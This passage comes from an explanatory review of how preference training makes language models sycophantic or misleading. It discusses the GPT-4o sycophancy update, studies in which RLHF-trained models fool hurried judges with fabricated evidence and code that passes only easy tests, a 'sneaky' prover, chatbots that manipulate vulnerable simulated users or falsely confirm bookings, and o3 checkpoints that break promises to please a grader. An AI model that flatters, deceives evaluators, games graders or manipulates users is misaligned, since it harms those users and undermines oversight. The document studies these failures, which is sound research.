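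**Average and extreme scores.** Under light pressure, the weight is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so whether training raises or lowers wrong agreement depends only on whether endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The difference between the two averages is called the mean reward gap. Stronger pressure can reverse the direction. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.1, while 99% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so persuasive that they score 1. Correcting answers have the higher average, so training with $\beta = 1$ lowers wrong agreement from 20% to 18.7%. Stronger pressure, with $\beta = 0.1$, raises it from 20% to 95%.

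Best-of-N follows a similar rule, provided no two answers tie. It multiplies an answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. With ten draws, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about a fiftieth as likely. Sycophancy rises if answers that endorse the user's view have a larger average multiplier than answers that don't.

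The reward gap comes from comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one, because comparisons within either group don't show which group evaluators favour. If evaluators' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, the mean reward gap equals the average, across these mixed pairs, of the log-odds that they choose the endorsing answer.

The average log-odds can be negative even when evaluators choose the endorsing answer most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the correction is so clear that they choose the endorsing answer only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose endorsing answers 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so training with light optimization pressure makes the model less sycophantic.

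Real choices never fit the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, then average log-odds above 0.22 for the endorsing answer guarantee a reward gap in its favour. Evaluators would reach that threshold by choosing the endorsing answer about 55.5% of the time in every pair.

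Evaluators might favour agreement out of politeness, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the person with the mistaken belief. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the three sets of comparisons also differ in many other ways.

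### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested their account by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

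They then ran best-of-N separately on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and on the rest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first set and fell on the second. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the instruction-tuned model it started from. Some of the best-of-N result is expected mathematically, because a score that favours endorsing answers should select more of them. The direction also carried over between models, which was less certain beforehand. The researchers had measured the reward gap on one model's answers and then optimized a different model.

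Testing a reward model on equal numbers of prompted answers of each kind shows which kind it favours. It doesn't show how often a model would produce an endorsing answer unprompted, which also determines how far sycophancy rises. Because the test began with finished reward models, it could not show that human preferences had caused them to favour one kind.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where preference training increased sycophancy even though the training pairs did not reward agreement. After this training, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%. This 20-point increase is far larger than the 3.3 points that Yang and colleagues measured for the same stage with a different test. An AI judge found that preferred and rejected answers agreed with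 users about equally often. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. The large model caved to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 learned this tendency from answers that showed no sign of it. OLMo 3 caved 35% of the time when the researchers trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

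Shapira and colleagues' reweighting result can still describe training on such data, because the preferred model's habits act as an implicit reward. Their explanation of where the reward comes from does not apply, since no evaluator favoured agreement. The increase in sycophancy therefore does not meet the definition of an amplified failure, although preference training made an existing habit more common.

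### Whether optimization can create a bias

Shapira and colleagues write that optimization pressure can amplify these biases but does not create them, so the biases must come from the reward. Their analysis holds the reward fixed, and optimizing against a fixed reward does not change which responses score higher.

Under this claim, optimization can still produce unfamiliar outputs. Multiplying probabilities cannot produce an answer whose probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability. If the base policy writes an answer once in a billion attempts, and that answer scores 2 points above all the others, ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it about a third of the output. Optimization has amplified that answer in the sense of the claim. Under the definitions used here, the failure is created if people almost never write such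 an answer and evaluators wrongly approve it. The same reweighting can therefore produce either kind of failure, depending on how common the output was to begin with.

On this definition, sycophancy is mostly not a created failure, since people often tell others what they want to hear. Giving in to a bare objection is harder to classify. Yao and colleagues argue that this behavior can't be amplified from their base models, because those models mostly keep their answers. But in the lineages where they could check, it appeared at instruction tuning, before any training on comparisons, and in Tülu 3 preference training reduced it. The models may therefore have learned it from the people or models that wrote the example answers. No study here measured how often people give in to the same objections, so the replacement test can't settle this.

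### Returning to the starting level

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the rest of preference training as undisturbed as possible. Among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. They prove that exactly one exists, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every endorsing answer:

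$$c(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the lease example, where endorsing answers had three times the weight, the penalty is 0.11. This exactly cancels their advantage, so the assistant goes back to wrongly agreeing 20% of the time. On questions where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero, and training can still reduce sycophancy.

The correction never reduces sycophancy below its starting level on the questions where it applies, and that level can be high. In the table above, preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure from 60.5% to 63.8%, so undoing the increase would still leave the model giving up most of them. A developer who wanted a lower rate would need a larger penalty or different data at an earlier stage.

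A separate penalty for each question would take too much computation and might not generalize to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all questions that reveal a user's false belief, which keeps average sycophancy from rising but lets it increase on individual questions. Both approaches need a detector that recognises agreement, even when an answer only implies it. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

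### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

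Shapira and colleagues' reward gap shows how a change in the weights on reward signals could do this. Suppose the main signal scores answers that endorse a user's claim 0.2 lower than answers that correct it, and users' ratings score them 0.3 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, endorsing answers score 0.15 lower overall. If each signal has half the weight, they score 0.05 higher, and training starts to favour them. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither the weights it used nor any measure of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

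OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on a model that had learned to please users, because the new training signal also relied on what users liked.

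In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement to quit her job does not yet know how quitting will turn out. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised the rate at which 14 models wrongly agreed by about 7 points on average, with no further training.

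OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own product, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings look good.

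## Evidence that training teaches models to mislead their evaluators

ChatGPT's users could read the flattery they were rating, but evaluators often have to judge work that they can't fully see or check. Training may then reward an output that is wrong but looks right. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward model trained on people's choices between video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers addressed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

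The robot hand is an anecdote. To show that training makes a language model more misleading, an experiment needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones independently of the evaluators, and a count of the wrong outputs the evaluators accept before and after training.

### Hurried judges of answers and programs

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

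Nobody judged the outputs by hand during training. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on about 8,500 arguments for QuALITY answers and the other on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a program as the evaluator. People in a pilot study had checked each piece of code with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the program gave a reward of 1 to code that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The correlation between correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49, so people's approval depended more on the easy tests than on whether the code worked.

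Human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Evaluator in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
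|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model fitted to verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept, covers only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, while the other columns cover all the questions.

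The paper's abstract gives increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the false positive rate, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers 59% more often and wrong programs 62% more often.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers under one reward model and 76% under the other, and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. But there were only ten programmers, and the programming result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

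The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent. In one, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the judge accepted the answer because the statistics supported it.

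Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed a judge's first test. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, which the model had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was tidy enough for the judge to find the mistake. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led judges to read the code less and rely more on tests.

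### What the models and reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), set out to build on this study and began by rerunning the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original study, reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. However, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which its makers hadn't known.

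A possible reason is in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged that the text wasn't enough for 86% to 88% of them. A model that guessed on these questions and answered the rest correctly would be right about 56% of the time. The model was already right about 52% of the time before training, so training had little room to make it more accurate.

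The reward models received even less. They were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could not tell real quotations from invented ones. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention this. Its appendix does omit the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of the story. Readers could therefore hardly have worked out that the reward models never received it.

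In their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before naming its answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

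They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which means that most of the improvement had come from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking (raising a reward without doing the task better). This run contradicts that claim, since the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the fall without the full text. They did not test those two changes separately. The original fall was also only about two points, so it matters more that accuracy didn't rise, and the missing text explains that well.

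They reran only one of the three settings in the table. They didn't rerun the setting with the other reward model, which had also never seen the stories, and for the programming task they only inspected the data and the code. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these two problems accounted for most of the effect on programs.

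They didn't repeat the study with human judges either. This matters because a model can be right more often and still be more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose the judges' false positive rates in the Chatbot Arena setting applied to every wrong answer. About 22% of all answers would be wrong and accepted before training, and about 35% after. If the repaired model's mistakes fooled people as often as the original trained model's did, the figure would be about 20%. Users would then accept slightly fewer wrong answers than before training, although any single wrong answer would be harder to catch.

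Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly truncates texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to simulate judges who don't have time to check a long article. They had not instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. In their view, the people it misled were different enough from the reward model for the effect to count as unintended. But they also called the work a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw in order to study it, whereas the paper had described a standard RLHF pipeline and presented the misleading behaviour as emerging naturally.

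The comparison with hurried judges is only partly convincing. The judges in the study's tests had the passage and three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read about a fifth of it, or they could look for the sentence that an argument quoted. The reward model could do neither. The comparison works better for longer documents. If the lease assistant never mentions the schedule on page 240, an evaluator with ten minutes has almost as little chance of seeing it as the reward model had of seeing the stories.

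The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers train on paid evaluators' judgments in the normal way. Fluri has since joined Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) in arguing, in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, that many such studies are too weak a foundation for critical safety decisions.

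### What a judge without the text produces

Under the replacement test, a person replacing the question-answering model would get only what the model had, which was the question, two options and the first 482 tokens of the story. She would have to guess most of the time and would be wrong about as often as the model, so the model's wrong choices look no worse than a person's.

A person who had seen only the opening of a story could say that it doesn't settle the question, and would rarely make up statistics to hide this. But someone told to defend an answer, as the model was, might bluff. Wen and colleagues didn't test human writers in this position, so we don't know how far the model's arguments differ from what people would write.

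The pressure test has only two measurements, before and after training, and the false positive rate rose between them. The starting model already invented evidence, so training didn't create the habit, but it made convincing fabrications more common. If readers seldom write such arguments, the fabrications count as a failure created by training.

People judging the outputs with the passage available accepted more of the wrong answers than before training. They would have noticed a flaw confined to the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, but training had produced arguments that worked on both the reward model and hurried readers. However, the reward model was so easy to satisfy because the researchers had withheld the text, and a reward model that can check the story might give low scores to most of the same arguments. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what optimization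 does when a judge can't check answers against the source, but poor evidence of how often ordinary judges are in that position.

The programming result is more convincing, because the two easy tests actually ran the code and people do check code this way. It is less clear that training created the failure. Programmers often write code that handles simple inputs and breaks on unusual ones. Rewarding code for passing easy tests would make such bugs a larger share of the mistakes, much as best-of-N removed the lease assistant's visible errors and left the fabricated clauses. The study didn't measure how often wrong programs written by people get past the same judges, so training may have only amplified an ordinary human failure.

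### Training on correct answers alone

Judges can make more mistakes after training even if the training did not exploit them. A model can become harder to check just because nothing rewards it for being easy to check.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment with grade-school maths problems. The researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that they had lightly tuned on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The evaluator was a program that compared each final answer with the known one. The model became highly accurate, but its solutions became very different from those that people write, and people working under a time limit found them difficult to evaluate.

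The program never approved a wrong answer and ignored how convincing a solution was. The loss of clarity therefore isn't a created failure, which by definition requires an evaluator's mistake. It resembles the errors of the learning process, except that no individual answer has to be wrong. The effect on a client could still be similar, since a lawyer who can't follow the lease assistant's reasoning won't notice when it goes wrong.

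Wen and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own result by training the same models on true correctness. The models earned a reward only if their answer to a question was right or their program passed every test. People then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the large increases.

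In both experiments, explanations got no better when only the final answer counted. Wen and colleagues' model gave mostly unconvincing arguments for its answers, and the judges tended to mark themselves unsure. On the programs, which had no separate explanation, judges became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to mislead. They trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover was told to be "helpful" half the time and "sneaky" the other half. In the sneaky role, any wrong solution received a higher reward than any right one, and the wrong solutions that most convinced the verifier received the highest. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds,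 so the sneaky prover had to find new ways to fool it.

The sneaky solutions' flaws became subtler over the rounds. GPT-4 rated more of their steps as correct, and people judged the solutions less accurately. People took no part in this training. A program determined whether solutions were correct, and the verifier, a language model, scored how persuasive they were. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions which were hard for a small model to catch were also hard for people. This makes it more plausible that arguments which satisfied Wen and colleagues' reward model could mislead people too. It doesn't show that a model will try to mislead anyone without a reward for doing so, since the sneaky role required wrong answers.

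### Rewards from users' reactions

Paid evaluators mostly reveal little about themselves to the model, but users reveal a good deal, and a model trained on users' reactions can learn to treat some users differently from others.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI later added before the GPT-4o update. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the study by Wen and colleagues.) The users were simulations. A copy of the same Llama model played them in most scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one where Llama was not realistic enough. In each round, the model talked to many users, the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and the new version talked to a fresh set. There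 were 28 scenarios with 128,000 opening situations, in four groups:

- **Therapy.** Users describe an urge, such as returning to drug use, and give a higher rating if the chatbot supports it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time and, by design, enjoy it if they do.
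- **Politics.** Users ask questions that reveal their opinions.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all cases, except in some of the advice scenarios and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage the therapy users' urges, leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. In the booking scenarios, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or raised doubts about the trip so they would give up on it. The same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

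Many real people would mark down a therapy chatbot that encouraged a relapse. The researchers therefore varied the share of users who reward such encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage relapse in those users and give sound advice to the rest. It identified these users from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

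This would be difficult to notice. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate harmful advice 1 and good advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98. A model that gives harmful advice only to the vulnerable users gets 1.00, so the average barely changes even though 2% of users now get harmful advice. The actual models also scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contain few conversations with such users.

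Two attempts to prevent the behaviour did not work reliably. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful therapy conversations, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenarios, it stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming a booking, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often let through.

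These results match what the pressure test predicts for a created failure. The false booking confirmations were close to zero at first and became more common over successive rounds of training, while the simulated users' standards stayed the same. The replacement test is harder to apply, since some human sales staff do mislead customers to get a good rating. More seriously, the researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same behaviour. The booking scenario is the most realistic in this respect, because even a careful user can't see an error shown only to the chatbot. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for the result to matter. They didn't run a trial with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such a model.

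In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used language models and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims that the models made.

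One method was best-of-N with a reward model. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The evaluator was therefore a model trained on the opinions real participants reported, and other participants provided the final measurement.

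Using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points on two open Llama models. With this selection, the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, shifted opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching or exceeding the much larger GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance. Selection added about 0.63 points on average for models that had already been through a developer's full training. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

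Across the instructions that the researchers tried, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. If the same rate applied, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, so most of it must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

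Hackenburg and colleagues report that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the reward measured only the change in opinion, and a false claim that nobody checks can change an opinion as well as a true one. The participants weren't evaluating accuracy, so they didn't wrongly approve anything as a judge might. The study also had no human persuaders under the same incentive. Campaigners may well become less accurate when they try harder to persuade, in which case part of the models' decline in accuracy could be an amplified human habit.

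### Whose preferences a trained model follows

A model can fool an evaluator through a narrow trick, such as writing code to pass the easiest tests, or through a more general habit of working out what the evaluator will reward and doing that. A model with the general habit could adapt to an evaluator it had never encountered, so the difference affects how the model behaves outside training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure reward-seeking in four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. This training run aimed at general capability and included no safety training. Some of the checkpoints already reasoned openly about graders, the automated processes that score a model's output. When a user asked one checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block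 of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

The researchers trained each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact. They did this because a model that is simply told what its grader likes may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then uses the quotation marks that the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

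For a feature $f$ of the code, let $R_1$ be how often it appears when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ how often it appears under the opposite beliefs. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in every possible pair, for each of three matters of coding style. This took 36 training runs per checkpoint, and they tested the results on 14 sets of coding tasks.

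Averaged over the tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. It partly failed on a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of the four sets.

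They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. Some copies of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and others had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
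|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted the task done therefore hardly changed its behaviour, but believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. The early and late checkpoints differed in a similar way on a second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

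Sensitivity to the grader rose across successive checkpoints, which resemble the steps of a pressure test. But capability training also changes other things, and later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and concluded that none accounts for the trend.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tasks for reward. On one of the three style features, the average preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. They note that the size of each change matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

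No person evaluated the outputs in any of these tests, and the training documents' claims about the grader were false. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to satisfy this fictional grader, so the experiment measures what the model would do for an evaluator's approval, not whether it can fool an evaluator. The replacement test has no obvious human counterpart, though an employee who keeps promises only when the annual review rewards it would be a fair comparison. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates in the table don't describe how a released model behaves.

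## Which failures the human-parity defence can excuse

Many employees would break a promise to a supervisor if their bonus depended on finishing the job. Someone could say the same in defence of the late o3 checkpoint, which usually broke its promise when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing. The human-parity defence has three steps:

1. The proposal promises only that the AI will do as well as a person we trust.
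2. In this case, that person would fail too.
3. So the case does not count against the proposal.

Step 2 can be read in two ways. "A human would do this" means the trusted person would act as the AI did if she had its task and its knowledge. "A human would fall for this" means she would accept the AI's output if she saw it.

A hurried lawyer might approve the lease assistant's fabricated clause, but she would not have invented it. Step 1 concerns conduct, so the defence works only if a human would also have fabricated the clause. If the assistant was trained on that lawyer's approval, her willingness to accept the clause explains how the failure arose but can't excuse it. People can easily confuse the claim that a human would approve an output with the claim that a human would produce it, because the same person often serves as both the baseline and the judge.

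Step 1 can also be false. A developer who builds an imitator can promise that it will match a person. RLHF instead trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and only the penalty for drifting from the base policy keeps the model close to what people would write. A model trained this way may still match people on a particular kind of mistake, but its defender has to show that for each kind.

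### What a faithful copy guarantees

Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He granted that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person, but said this isn't true of a system that learns to maximize the person's approval.

His example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. A developer can run the program to check that it works, but she can't easily rule out that it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A system rewarded for working solvers could give her one with a hidden transmitter, and she would accept it. A programmer asked for a cube solver would not have built the transmitter, and neither would an exact copy of that programmer.

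Real copies are inexact, and Yudkowsky argued that the guarantee then depends on how they differ from the original. An imitator that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would almost certainly leave out the transmitter. One that could only pass for human under questioning would offer no protection against anything the questioner can't detect, and training a system to pass such a test is again training it for approval.

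Yudkowsky also thought that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, playing Go so much like the master Shūsaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. An AI able to copy a person exactly might therefore already be dangerous. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation.

In the best case for the defence, the imitation can be far from perfect. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction even with such control. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone on both counts. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and therefore away from this outcome. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts it has to justify every step of their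 account.

Most of the stories they examine involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own ends. In one, which they trace to Yudkowsky, predicting a person well requires choosing what to pay attention to. Some part of the system makes these choices to improve its predictions, and it could predict more accurately if it controlled the world's resources, so it tries to seize them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would learn from experience what its choices do, and that its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which the choices affect nothing else explains that experience, and it is simpler than a model in which they affect the outside world through a particular computer on Earth. The part would therefore have no reason to think that it could seize anything.

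Christiano describes another scenario, though Cohen and Hutter report that he considers it only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build. A very good predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data. These beings would reproduce human behaviour faithfully until a well-timed "mistake" served their interests, and the predictor would copy the mistake. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose our world from some range of important worlds. The predictor should give more weight to the hypothesis that the data comes directly from that range, which is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

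These replies depend on what an advanced learning system would find simple, which nobody can yet measure. The argument also covers only systems trained purely by imitation, and developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning for most leading models. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that imitating human thought will be economically competitive when AI transforms the world at about 50-50.

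A further difficulty is that training on predictions hardly penalizes rare departures from human behaviour. Suppose an imitator gives harmful messages a total probability of one in a million and otherwise predicts perfectly. Each human message then lowers its likelihood, relative to an honest predictor's, by about one part in a million. After a million messages, the odds favour the honest predictor by only about 2.7 to 1, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. Yudkowsky made this calculation for a scheme in which each sample was a person's full day of thought. Christiano replied that a cleverer method could probably expose each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples.

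Inexact imitation matters most if some part of the imitator is aiming for a harmful mistake at a chosen moment. Ordinary inexactness produces mistakes more or less at random, and a random mistake is unlikely to be the one message that does great damage. Cohen and Hutter's case therefore depends on their claim that no part of an imitator would have such an aim.

### Whether biased ratings would be lethal or only costly

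Yudkowsky argues against relying on human ratings in item 20 of his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. People who rate outputs make regular, predictable errors, he says, so a system that learns to predict their ratings well must also learn to predict their errors. If a system learned perfectly what earns high ratings and then maximized it perfectly, he writes, "that kills them", meaning the raters.

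In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asked why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. It seemed to him that people would only lose some value where the ratings were wrong.

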